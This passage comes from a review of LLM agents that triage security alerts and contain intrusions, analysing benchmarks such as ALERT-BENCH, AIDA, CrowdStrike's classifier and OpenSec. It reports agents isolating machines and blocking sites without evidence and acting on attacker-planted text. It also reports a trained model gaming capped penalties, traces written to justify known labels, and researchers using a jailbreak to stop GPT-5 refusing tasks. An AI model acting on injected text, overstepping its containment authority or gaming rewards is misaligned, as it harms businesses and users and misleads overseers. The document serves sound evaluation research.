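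Across the five approaches, 1,148 investigations ended with the agent dismissing the alert after finding no records, and 211 of those alerts, or 18.4%, were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so the empty searches were nearly useless as evidence, and the agents would have done about as well by closing the same number of alerts at random. Dismissing alerts this way looks harmless in day-to-day use because the other 937 dismissals were correct.

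In a later test, the researchers' own system missed an attack in which someone requested one guessed folder name after another. The agent searched for the web path named in the alert, which the attacker had tried only once, and found nothing except the alert itself. A search for the attacker's network address would probably have found the rest of the scan.

A query can also be wrong without producing an error. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent deliberately flawed queries to commercial data services. A search for people with the seniority "vp" returned 28,417 results, while the same search with "vice_president" returned none and gave no warning. Twelve models faced with such failures noticed them in 12% of cases and never repaired the query. In 41% of cases, they told the user that nothing matched. Some of the researchers work for Monid, whose platform they used to reach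 the services. The study did not cover SIEMs, but the same failure can happen when an agent searches for a name in a SIEM that stores users by account number.

The link between empty searches and missed attacks in ALERT-BENCH is only a correlation. Some attacks leave few traces beyond the alert, which would produce both empty searches and a weaker case for escalation. Empty searches also cannot explain most of the misses, because 391 of the 602 came after at least one search had returned something.

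Some experimental evidence suggests that fruitless searching itself makes agents less accurate. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a test in which agents answered general questions using a search index from which researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. All the models did worse with this index than with no search at all, which suggests that irrelevant results drew them away from answers they already had. Similarly, a triage agent that finds nothing further may give too little weight to evidence in the alert itself, such as the name of a scanning tool or a suspicious web path.

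An agent should search more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, because a dismissed alert may not be reviewed again. None of the five approaches did so consistently. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before dismissing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 and 2.55. Only Direct-Prompt found as much before dismissing as before escalating.

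Models newer than GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025, also stop early. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks such as handling refunds and managing infrastructure. In 175 of these tasks, the right course was to complete certain checks and then change nothing. Claude Opus 5 stopped before completing the checks in 35% to 37% of these cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 30% to 35%, depending on the software that ran the agent. Across all the models tested, the range was 22% to 63%.

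### Asking the agent to check itself

Self-Refine's review stage changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. Chain-of-Verification's review stage corrected 25 errors and introduced 132. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification's false alarms also rose, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67.

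The reviews did pick out errors somewhat better than chance. Before its review, Self-Refine had about 117 verdicts wrong and 1,130 right. It then changed 14% of the wrong ones and 7% of the right ones. But a review increases the number of right verdicts only if

share of wrong verdicts repaired × number wrong > share of right verdicts broken × number right

There were almost ten right verdicts for every wrong one. To avoid lowering accuracy, the review needed to be about ten times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one, but it was only twice as likely. Self-review is risky for the same reason in any SOC where the agent is already right most of the time.

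Self-Refine also made 74 of its 95 reversals without any new record. Self-review can work under better conditions. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that it improved results on average across seven sets of tasks, most of all on logic problems, where a model can check a proposed solution against explicit rules. On those problems, the review spoiled at most 2.1% of answers for any of the five models, compared with up to 13.25% on general reasoning and expert exam questions. Triage has no such rules, so an agent can't tell by rereading its notes whether seven logins in three minutes are normal for this user.

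### AIDA: a separate challenger and a higher bar for dismissal

The system that closed the mail login alert in the first section is called AIDA, and Tsegai and colleagues designed it around these failures. Its three instances of the model divide the work as follows:

1. The Strategist asks for up to five searches. An ordinary program runs them and adds the results to a permanent record, which distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run.
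2. The Strategist commits to a thesis, meaning a proposed verdict with the evidence for it. If it has used up its searches, it must commit on what it has.
3. The Adversary sees the thesis and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It checks that the cited facts are in the record, then looks for evidence that contradicts the thesis or is still missing.
4. The Judge weighs the thesis and the challenge. It may escalate only on concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss, it needs either evidence that positively explains the activity as harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert.
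5. If something important is missing, the Judge can order another round of searches, up to three rounds in all.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA caught 218 attacks and missed 7, or 3.1%. It raised 12 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.958, and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. An investigation took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents. At the alert volumes of the supercomputing centre described in the first section, investigations would cost between $2,600 and $14,600 a day.

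The challenge and judgment steps reduced false alarms but not missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, always to close a benign alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. The Strategist alone had therefore identified the same 218 attacks, with 43 false alarms instead of 12. No GPT-4.1 investigation went to a second round, so the option to ask for more evidence did not affect these results.

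An ablation on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attacks, supports the same conclusion. The last role named in each row makes the final decision.

| Roles | Attacks caught, of 54 | False alarms, of 246 | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 50 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist, Adversary | 51 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist, Judge | 52 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| Strategist, Adversary, Judge | 50 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

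The full system clearly outperforms only the version without a Judge. Its leads over the other two versions could be due to chance, so a SOC could reasonably drop the Adversary and save more than half the tokens.

The Strategist does much better than the five earlier approaches, but the experiments do not separate the effect of the advice in its prompt from that of its structure. The advice is aimed at the earlier approaches' main failure. It tells the model that finding no related events is not evidence that an alert is benign, that the alert's own content may be the only trace of a scan, and that signs of an attacker's tools are reason enough to escalate. The structure includes a fixed point at which the model must commit to a decision.

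Lin and colleagues gave three other models a general warning that missing evidence does not imply safety, but it had no clear effect on whether they acted. The specific advice about scans may therefore matter more than the general warning. The researchers also finalized AIDA's prompts using 170 other alerts from the same four days, so the advice may suit this attacker unusually well.

AIDA investigates more before it dismisses an alert than before it escalates one, averaging 4.8 tool calls compared with 2.3. But it still missed attacks more often when a search found nothing. Only ten of its 225 attack investigations included an empty search, and AIDA missed the attack in four of those ten, compared with three of the other 215.

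### What the sample leaves untested

Two of Wazuh's detection rules, both for web server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A filter that escalated every alert from these two rules and closed everything else would score an F1 of 0.989, higher than AIDA, without using a model or running a search. Choosing that filter would require seeing the correct labels first, and in most companies a broken link can cause the same kind of error. The sample contains no harmless web errors, so it doesn't test whether AIDA would recognise one. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that did not come from the web scans.

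The researchers also tested AIDA on a second scenario, in which the attacker went further, cracking passwords and stealing data. Of the 337 alerts, 20 (about 6%) came from attacks. AIDA caught 19 of these and raised two false alarms, which is encouraging, but 20 attack alerts are too few to establish a miss rate.

The results also depend on the model. On the 300-alert subset, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.952, but the much larger GPT-OSS 120B reached only 0.717 and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.098.

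Attacks are also much rarer in practice. AIDA's false positive rate in the main test was about 1.2%. The first section's example had 10,000 alerts, ten of them from attacks. At AIDA's rate, those alerts would produce about 117 false alarms, still far fewer than the 500 in that example, and precision would be about 8%.

### Other standards for closing an alert

CORTEX (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system, also divides the work between agents. One agent chooses which checks suit the alert, others carry them out, and a last one writes the verdict, escalating the alert if any check warrants it. On investigations recorded in working SOCs, its F1 score for alerts that needed action was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. CORTEX used nearly six times as many tokens and took about two and a half minutes per alert. The reported false positive rate fell from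 24.9% to 14.2%, but the paper's definition doesn't make clear whether this counts benign alerts that the system escalated or alerts that it wrongly dismissed. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security, a security company.

CORTEX sorts alerts that need no action into four categories, one of which, "undetermined", is for insufficient evidence. If the agents learn nothing about an alert, it can therefore be classed as needing no action. AIDA's Judge is instructed to treat insufficient evidence as a reason to keep looking.

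In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) enforce a strict standard through testing instead of instruction. Their system repeatedly rewrites a guide for the triage agent using 100 past alerts of one type, and it accepts a final version only if the agent catches every attack among them. They tested it on 150 later alerts of each of four types from a large company's SOC. Without a guide, the agent missed 0% to 23% of the attacks, depending on the alert type. With a guide, it missed none in three types but about 12 of 60 in the fourth, so catching every attack in the past alerts did not guarantee that the agent would catch every later one.

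The same experiment shows the danger of tuning an agent for accuracy. On 150 alerts about stolen Windows password hashes, 19 of which were attacks, a rival method with no special rule about missed attacks raised accuracy from 55% to 87%, but recall, the share of attacks caught, fell from 83% to 49%. The strict guide caught all 19 attacks but escalated about half of the benign alerts. An alert counted as an attack only if the company's analysts had escalated it, so dismissing an attack that the analysts had missed would count as correct.

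### When the evidence comes with the alert

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents SIABench, a benchmark in which each agent receives an alert and a recording of about 10,000 network packets. The agent examines the recording with standard command-line tools and decides whether the alert is real. It does not have to find the relevant records in a SIEM. The results for the two datasets combined are much better than those in ALERT-BENCH.

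| Model | Attacks caught, of 55 | Benign alerts dismissed, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 (95%) | 80 (100%) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54 (98%) | 73 (91%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 (93%) | 68 (85%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 (85%) | 46 (58%) |

GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4.1, which explains part of the difference, but model strength can't explain the last row. GPT-4o-mini is older and smaller than GPT-4.1, yet it caught 85% of the attacks, compared with 60% for GPT-4.1's best approach, although it also escalated 34 of the 80 benign alerts. This fits the view that much of the difficulty in triage is finding the right records.

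The comparison is loose, however. Many of SIABench's attacks, such as traffic floods and password guessing, fill a recording with evidence. Some of the benign recordings contain no attack traffic, whereas a SIEM mixes benign and attack activity. Supplying the records also would not have prevented every error in ALERT-BENCH, where Direct-Prompt still dismissed 28% of attacks after its searches had returned something.

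In the second part of SIABench, the agent again receives the files but has to reconstruct a whole incident by answering several questions about it. GPT-5 answered 81% of the questions per incident on average, after the researchers used a jailbreak prompt to stop it rejecting some tasks as policy violations. It answered every question correctly in only 5 of the 25 incidents, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 8. Both models most often failed because of an earlier failure. For example, an agent that could not extract a malicious PDF from a recording could not answer the later questions about what the PDF did.

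## Endpoint detections: training a model to reason and to know when it is right

The agents in SIABench received the evidence along with the alert, but they were general models not specially trained for triage. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained one model on real alerts to reason in writing before giving a verdict, and a second to estimate whether that verdict was right. A SOC could then let the system close the alerts with the highest estimates and leave the rest to analysts. The researchers work for CrowdStrike, which sells automated triage and advertises that it agrees with the company's own analysts over 98% of the time. The study's figures come from a different test and are lower.

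### The detections

The alerts, which the company calls detections, come from software that monitors individual Windows machines. Each record describes the program that triggered the alert, the programs that started it, how common the file is, the suspected attack technique and the severity. Some fields nearly reveal the answer, much like the planted hints in an earlier section. One gives the percentage of detections that proved to be real threats, and another may contain an assessment by the company's threat hunters.

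In one example, the software flagged PowerPoint as a possible target of process injection, in which an attacker runs code inside another program. The model reasoned that a Windows service had started PowerPoint in a normal way, that the file was common and that the threat percentage was zero. It labelled the detection benign, with a confidence of 0.99.

Analysts at a large SOC had labelled every detection malicious or benign, and the researchers treated these labels as correct. They used 388,336 detections from eight weeks for training, 59,162 from the next two weeks to choose settings and thresholds (validation), and 42,686 from the week after that for testing. The classifier was Nemotron-3-Nano, an open model from Nvidia with 30 billion parameters.

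### Accurate rules and useful reasoning

Khanna and colleagues began training by optimising the prompt. They used a program to test prompts and a larger model to suggest changes based on the results. Their own prompt reached 62.0% accuracy on the validation data. Optimising for accuracy alone raised this to 87.5%, but the best-scoring prompt consisted of rigid rules, such as calling a detection benign if the file's prevalence was at least 70. They rejected it because the rules were brittle and the traces it produced did not help analysts.

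They then had a language model rate each prompt from 0 to 1 on five qualities, including whether it encouraged reasoning and drew on several fields. The new score was

score = accuracy × lowest of the five ratings

A prompt with 87.5% accuracy and a lowest rating of 0.4 would score 0.35, while one with 72% accuracy and a lowest rating of 0.9 would score 0.65. The prompt that won under this rule had 72.0% accuracy.

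The later training stages recovered the lost accuracy, reaching 87.7% on a sample of the validation data. The rejected rules had achieved almost exactly the same accuracy without any training of the model. The study gives no test result for the rules, so it is unknown whether they would have stayed as accurate on new detections.

The rejected prompt may also have produced more faithful explanations. If the prompt imposes a cut-off of 70 and the model cites it, the explanation is thin but probably gives the real reason. The chosen prompt instructs the model to weigh the signals in relative terms and not let any single field decide the outcome. The resulting trace will tend to read like a balanced assessment even when one field, such as the threat percentage, decided the verdict.

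### Traces from a model that knew the answer

The next stage was self-training, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts. The classifier worked through detections over 25 rounds, with priority given to those that were hard for it, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the traces that led to the right label.

When the classifier got a detection wrong, the researchers gave the original model the correct label and asked it for an analysis that supported the label. At first, the model often wrote that the answer was "malicious" because the prompt said so, so they told it to write as if it had reached the conclusion itself. A larger model then rated each analysis from 1 to 5 on how independent it seemed, and those that scored at least 3 became training data. Self-training as a whole raised validation accuracy from 72.0% to 81.7%.

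The traces produced from a known label are unfaithful by design, because the label determined the conclusion and the filter rejected any trace that revealed this. The finished classifier doesn't receive the correct label, so its own traces can't be unfaithful in that particular way. But some of its training examples were produced by justifying a given conclusion, so it may have learned to choose a conclusion first and then find reasons for it. Khanna and colleagues did not test for this.

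Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, give a reason to doubt the filter. They asked a model to write the reasoning that leads from a general chatbot question to a known answer. They measured how strongly the answer steered the writing by comparing how predictable each word was with and without the answer in view. Telling the model not to reveal the answer slightly reduced the overlap in wording, from 41.9 to 40.2 on their scale, but increased the steering from 47.5 to 52.5. A judge that reads only the finished text, as in the triage study, can easily miss this dependence.

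### Rewarding correct verdicts

In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the classifier wrote 16 responses to each detection. A response earned one point if its format and label were both right, and zero otherwise. The traces became shorter during this stage, and the average response fell from 426 tokens to under 300.

This reward does not depend on the content of the trace, so the model loses no reward for a false or irrelevant reason as long as the label is right. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that rewarding only the outcome made small reasoning models write more unsupported statements in traces that reached correct answers.

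A reasoning trace can also lose its influence on the answer during training. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut traces short, as Lanham and colleagues had done, and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed (0 means no change). As a model with 3 billion parameters trained with rewards only for correct answers, this measure fell on 19 of 40 reasoning tasks. It ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model had largely settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

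On eight tasks where the measure had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 64 traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. The measure ended at about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the traces. Self-training may have protected the triage classifier in a similar way. However, the stronger model had explained its steps as if teaching a student, while some of the triage traces were justifications chosen because they sounded independent.

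### Why the label's probability stops being useful

When a classifier writes only a label, the probability it assigns to that label measures its confidence. If it gave "benign" a probability of 0.6, a SOC could pass the detection to an analyst. This doesn't work when the classifier reasons first. Its trace already ends with a statement such as "this is malicious", so the matching label gets a probability near 1 whether or not it is right.

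The probability of a label for a given detection can be written as

P(label | detection) = sum over traces of P(trace | detection) × P(label | detection, trace)

Once a trace has reached a verdict, the last term is close to 0 or 1, and nearly all the uncertainty is in which trace the model writes. Suppose six traces out of ten would end in "malicious" and four in "benign". The label in each response would have a probability close to 1, although the model's overall probability for "malicious" is only 0.6.

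*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) reports this effect in models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model gave a measurement as 3 inches instead of 2, and its confidence in the wrong answer rose as its trace converged on it. Across the paper's tests, reasoning usually improved accuracy but made the answer's probability worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained a good guide to whether an answer was right, as the formula suggests, because repeated sampling shows how the traces divide among different answers.

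Agreement between attempts can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, though. After self-training, the triage classifier gave the wrong label in all eight attempts for 5.4% of a validation sample. Asking a model for its confidence also has problems, since *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models are generally overconfident and become more so with deeper reasoning.

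### A second model as calibrator

Khanna and colleagues instead trained a separate copy of Nemotron as a calibrator. It takes the detection, the trace and the label as input and outputs "correct" or "incorrect" without generating any reasoning of its own, so the probability of its answer is still informative. They trained it on four of the classifier's responses to each training detection, each marked right or wrong.

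The researchers ranked the validation verdicts by the calibrator's score and set two thresholds. Above the first, 98% of the detections labelled benign really were benign, which analysts considered accurate enough to close them automatically. Above the second, 99% of the detections labelled malicious were attacks, which was accurate enough to move them to the front of the queue.

The untrained calibrator gave nearly every verdict a score of about 0.73, so no threshold could separate the reliable verdicts from the rest, and the system closed none of the benign detections. With a trained calibrator, even the classifier that had only the optimised prompt could close 39.2% of them, at a precision of 88.7%.

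The researchers believe that the trace gives the calibrator more useful information than the detection alone. Their experiments don't establish this, because the researchers did not train a calibrator with only the detection and the label as input.

### Results on the following week

The classifier labelled 82.6% of the test detections correctly. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models without this training, labelled 66.6% correctly on 1,000 of the same detections and dismissed 53% of the attacks. This comparison is weak evidence about reasoning ability, because the classifier had learned from hundreds of thousands of these analysts' decisions.

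A better comparison is a copy of Nemotron that the researchers trained on the same task to write only a label. The table uses the two high-confidence thresholds. Precision for closures is the share of closed detections that were benign.

| | Reasoning with calibrator | Label only |
|---|---|---|
| Benign detections closed | 64.8% | 21.8% |
| Precision of closures | 90.8% | 98.3% |
| Attacks prioritised | 53.0% | 34.7% |
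| Precision of prioritised detections | 98.9% | 98.3% |

Khanna and colleagues present the difference in closures as a gain of 43 percentage points, but the reasoning system closed more benign detections partly because it made more mistakes. At a looser threshold, the label-only model closed 75.6% of benign detections with 89.2% precision. That is considerably more closures for slightly lower precision, so the results don't show that reasoning improves automatic closure. The evidence that reasoning helps prioritise attacks is stronger, because the reasoning system found more attacks and was also more precise.

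The study doesn't give an overall accuracy for the label-only model, but its other results imply at least 83%, assuming about 39% of the test detections were benign. That share follows from the scores of the five untrained models. Reasoning therefore probably did not raise accuracy. It gave analysts a text to read, but the researchers did not measure how often that text was correct.

### What a shift in the data did to automatic closure

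At the chosen threshold, closures were 98.0% precise on the validation data but only 90.8% precise in the test week. Of every 1,000 automatic closures, 92 were attacks, compared with the 20 that the analysts had been prepared to accept. If the 39% estimate holds for the whole test set, the system would have closed about 11,900 detections that week, including about 1,100 attacks, or 4% of all the attacks.

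Khanna and colleagues attribute the drop to the classifier, which was 4.4 percentage points less accurate on the test data. A change in the mix of detections probably also contributed, since their results imply that at least half of the validation detections were benign, compared with about 39% in the test week. The mix can't explain the whole drop, because the system also closed a smaller share of the benign detections, 64.8% compared with 80.0% in validation.

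In a SOC where only 1% of detections were attacks, the same behaviour would give closures a precision of about 99.9%, even though the system would still be dismissing 4% of the attacks.

### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can also learn to report a usable confidence itself. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model answer factual questions and then state a confidence p. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the model's true chance of being right is q, its expected reward is

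q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

The average reward is highest when p = q, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 0.95 gives about 0.43.

Training cut the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. In a comparison with other methods, training reduced the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.5 from 88.5% to 3.2%. Rescaling the original model's confidence instead left more than half of its wrong answers above 0.5.

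But a low calibration error is not enough for a SOC. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien et al., 2026) points out that a model can achieve one by stating its average accuracy every time, which gives no indication of which answers are wrong. A model in the simulated company network described later states 0.9 confidence on every answer. The paper's method trains a model to estimate, before reasoning, how often it would solve the problem over many attempts and, after reasoning, how likely its answer is to be right. In triage, a SOC could use the first estimate to send difficult alerts straight to an analyst.

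On two of three unfamiliar question sets, Finlay and colleagues obtained the lowest calibration error of the methods they compared. Neither method has had a test like CrowdStrike's, which uses data from later weeks, some of it produced by people trying to avoid detection.

### Abstaining with a guarantee

Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to put a formal limit on errors. In Li's tests, a language model assigns a probability to each of several attack techniques, and a rule decides whether to accept its answer or pass the alert to an analyst. For a limit of 5%, the rule works as follows:

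1. Take 200 alerts whose technique is known. For each, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true technique.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the 191st as the cut-off.
3. For a new alert, list every technique whose score is at or below the cut-off.
4. If the list contains exactly one technique, accept it. Otherwise, pass the alert to an analyst.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.6, so a technique needs a probability of at least 0.4 to make the list. The system accepts the top answer when the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but defers when they are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. It can accept a wrong answer only when the true technique is missing from the list, which happens for at most about 5% of alerts.

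The guarantee requires the known and new alerts to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they could have come from the same source in any order. An attacker who changes methods breaks this assumption, and ordinary week-to-week changes can break it too.

The limit also has a loophole, because it caps errors as a share of all alerts, including those the system defers. A system that defers every alert would therefore meet it. In one of Li's tests, Google's Gemma-2 9B handled only 9.9% of alerts and got 36.3% of those wrong. Its errors were still within the 5% limit, at 3.6% of all alerts (0.099 × 0.363). The CrowdStrike system would also meet the limit, since the attacks it wrongly closed made up about 2.6% of all test detections.

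Li therefore adds a minimum share of alerts that the system must handle. If it handles at least 80% and its errors stay below 5% of all alerts, then at most 6.25% of the alerts it handles can be wrong (0.05 / 0.80). Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, an average of 3.6% of the accepted answers were wrong. But the model only had to choose between a few techniques, and every alert was an attack, so the tests did not measure how safely a system could dismiss benign alerts.

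A threshold set on past data is not guaranteed to keep its precision after conditions change, so Khanna and colleagues recommend continued monitoring and periodic recalibration. Analysts could monitor closures by reviewing a random sample. Among 100 closures, they would expect to find about two attacks if the threshold still worked as intended, and about nine at the test week's precision. The study estimates that manual review takes roughly an hour per detection, so each check would take about 100 hours.

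## Containing an intrusion: finding the real threat and acting on the wrong targets too

An agent that wrongly closes an alert leaves an attack running. An agent with the authority to contain attacks can also do damage itself, by cutting off a server that the business needs or locking an employee out. To measure this, Jarrod Barnes built OpenSec, a simulator in which the agent carries out its decisions instead of recommending them. *frontier security agents lack restraint* (Barnes, 2026) reports that all eight models tested identified the real threat when they acted, but also contained at least one wrong target in 45% to 97.5% of episodes.

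### An episode of OpenSec

Each episode is one intrusion, and the defending agent has 15 steps to investigate and contain it. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to copy it out of the network. A second language model plays the attacker and has to follow these stages in order, though a later case uses attackers who adapt. New log entries appear as the attack advances.

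The defender has seven tools. To investigate, it can search the logs, open an alert or open an email. To contain the attack, it can isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset a user's account. The seventh tool submits a report, which ends the episode.

A program scores the actions against an answer key, so no judge model is involved. An agent that writes "isolate this machine" in its report without calling the tool gets no credit for containment. Barnes uses five measures:

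- Containment rate: the share of episodes in which the agent contains anything, right or wrong.
- False positive rate: the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment. In earlier sections this term meant the share of benign alerts that an agent escalates, but every OpenSec episode contains an attack.
- Evidence-gated action rate (EGAR): the share of containment actions for which the agent had already retrieved trusted evidence about the target.
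- Time to first containment: the step at which the agent first contains something.
- Blast radius: the number of wrong containment actions divided by the number of correct ones.

Suppose an agent reads a laptop's logs and correctly isolates the laptop at step 6. It then resets the right user's account and blocks the company's payroll site, without looking up either one. The episode counts towards both the containment rate and the false positive rate. The EGAR is 1/3, the time to first containment is 6 and the blast radius is 1/2.

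### Acting less often and acting more accurately

Barnes published results for the first four models in the table in January 2026 and had added the other four by 19 February. Each model played 40 episodes. The fourth column, which is not from Barnes, divides the false positive rate by the containment rate to give the share of episodes with a wrong action among those in which the model acted.

| Model | Containment rate | False positive rate | Wrong action when it acted (derived) | EGAR | First containment (step) | Blast radius |
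|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 62.6% | 7.8 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 72.2% | 9.8 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 62% | 35.2% | 4.3 | 0.21 |
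| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 86% | 26.7% | 10.6 | 0.69 |

Sonnet 4.5 has a much lower false positive rate than GPT-5.2, but much of its apparent restraint comes from acting less often. It contained nothing in 15 of its 40 episodes, and 18 of the other 25 included a wrong action. For the first four models, the derived share of episodes with a wrong action, among those in which the model acted, is between 70% and 83%. Kimi K2.5 has the same low false positive rate as Sonnet 4.5, but it chose a wrong target in 18 of the 21 episodes in which it acted.

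A single wrong action makes an episode a false positive, even if all the others were correct. The models look better when measured by blast radius. GPT-5.2's blast radius of 0.45 means that about 31% of its containment actions were wrong. The share for Sonnet 4.6 is 28%, although it took at least one wrong action in 37 of 40 episodes. Most actions therefore hit a correct target, which fits Barnes's statement that the models find the real threat, though the table has no column for correct identification.

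### A fast episode and a slow one

In an episode that Barnes presents as typical, GPT-5.2 at step 3 comes across text that the attacker planted, and it begins containment at step 4. By then the attacker has used the stolen credentials but has not reached a second machine. From then on, GPT-5.2 mixes correct actions with wrong ones.

Sonnet 4.5 encounters its planted text around step 7, keeps investigating and first acts at step 11, after the attacker has reached the data. Investigating longer doesn't guarantee that it acts only on real threats. In another published episode, it investigates until step 11, correctly isolates a machine at step 12, then blocks a harmless domain at step 13 before submitting its report.

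Across episodes, GPT-5.2 repeatedly isolated the machine that the attacker moves to later and blocked harmless billing and human resources sites. Barnes concludes that the model acts on general ideas from training about which targets matter, not on the evidence in the episode. The low EGAR supports this, since 62.5% of GPT-5.2's containment actions came before it had any trusted evidence about the target. Isolating the machine is a more debatable error than blocking the sites, because a SOC that knew an attacker held working credentials might well isolate the likely next target as a precaution.

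Barnes's other evidence for learned habits is weaker. All eight models began with the same three look-ups in the same order, but they had only three investigative tools, and starting with the logs and the alert is sensible anyway. Barnes also suggests that Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which put safety first, may explain Sonnet 4.5's caution. But the two newer Claude models acted in every episode and had the highest false positive rates.

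### Looking before acting

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 also had the two highest EGARs, yet they acted on wrong targets in almost every episode. This is possible because the EGAR only measures whether the agent retrieved trusted evidence mentioning the target. A log entry that shows a machine working normally counts as much as one that shows an attacker using it. A high EGAR therefore doesn't mean that the evidence justified the actions, though a low one is still a warning sign.

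The same record could help test whether an agent's explanations are faithful. If an agent isolates a machine and only then searches its logs, a report that gives those logs as the reason can be correct but not faithful. Barnes did not compare the reports with the order of the tool calls, but has published all 320 episodes, so other researchers could make the comparison.

Barnes also counted how often an agent executed an action containing something that appeared only in the planted text, such as a domain name. Depending on the model, the rate was 0% to 7.5% for crude attempts, 15% to 45% for text that blended in with ordinary security records, and 0% to 15% for more complex attempts. Opus 4.6 (45%) and Sonnet 4.6 (42.5%) had the highest rates for text that blended in. Because every scenario contained planted text, the results can't show how many of the wrong containments would have happened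 without it.

### What the score rewards

An agent gains 1 point for a correct containment, loses 0.5 for a wrong one and loses 0.1 for every step. Barnes left out a penalty for missed containment because, with one, a model could score well by containing everything.

Even so, the score encourages guessing. If an agent thinks that a machine is compromised with probability p, isolating it changes the expected score by

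p − 0.5(1 − p) − 0.1 = 1.5p − 0.6

which is positive whenever p is above 0.4. The OpenSec leaderboard (2026) adds that the deduction for wrong actions stops at 1 point for each type of action. After two wrong isolations, a third guess costs only the 0.1 for the step and is worth making at any probability above 0.1.

The eight models were not trained on this score, so it can't explain their behaviour. Barnes did train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the score's components. The trained model contained something in 75% of episodes and chose a wrong target in 70%, which is 93% of the episodes in which it acted. Barnes concludes that it learned to act more, accept the capped penalties and collect the points for correct actions. However, Barnes compares it with Sonnet 4.5 rather than with Qwen3-4B before training, so it is unclear how much the training changed. Barnes suggests adding the EGAR to the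 reward. Given Sonnet 4.6's results, a model trained that way might learn only to make a perfunctory look-up before each action.

A fixed penalty also ignores how much the targets differ. Let L be the loss that a correct containment prevents and C the cost of a wrong one. Acting is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (L + C)

If the attack would cost 20 times as much as needlessly isolating a laptop, isolation makes sense when the probability that the laptop is compromised is above about 5%. If the machine is a payment server whose outage would cost as much as the attack, the threshold is 50%. Some of the wrong containments in OpenSec could therefore be reasonable decisions given the risk, and Barnes's results do not separate these from careless ones.

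OpenSec measures the benefits of acting even less well than the harms. Barnes writes that the attack advances regardless of what the defender does. So although the attacker always got as far as copying data out in the 15 episodes in which Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing, those episodes don't show that earlier containment would have stopped the theft. OpenSec also doesn't count any harm that GPT-5.2 might have prevented by acting quickly.

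Forty episodes per model is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for Sonnet 4.5's 72% runs from about 52% to 86%, which includes the derived figures for the other three models in the original test. Opus 4.6's 39 out of 40 is clearly worse. There is no human baseline for how often an experienced analyst given 15 steps would contain a wrong target.

The test settings also matter. According to the leaderboard, the test limited replies to 600 tokens and used default settings, under which Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did no extended reasoning. Barnes also found that models acted less readily in early versions of the simulator, which did not label how trustworthy each piece of evidence was. The rates may therefore change considerably with how a SOC presents its evidence, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

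### Correct diagnosis, incomplete response

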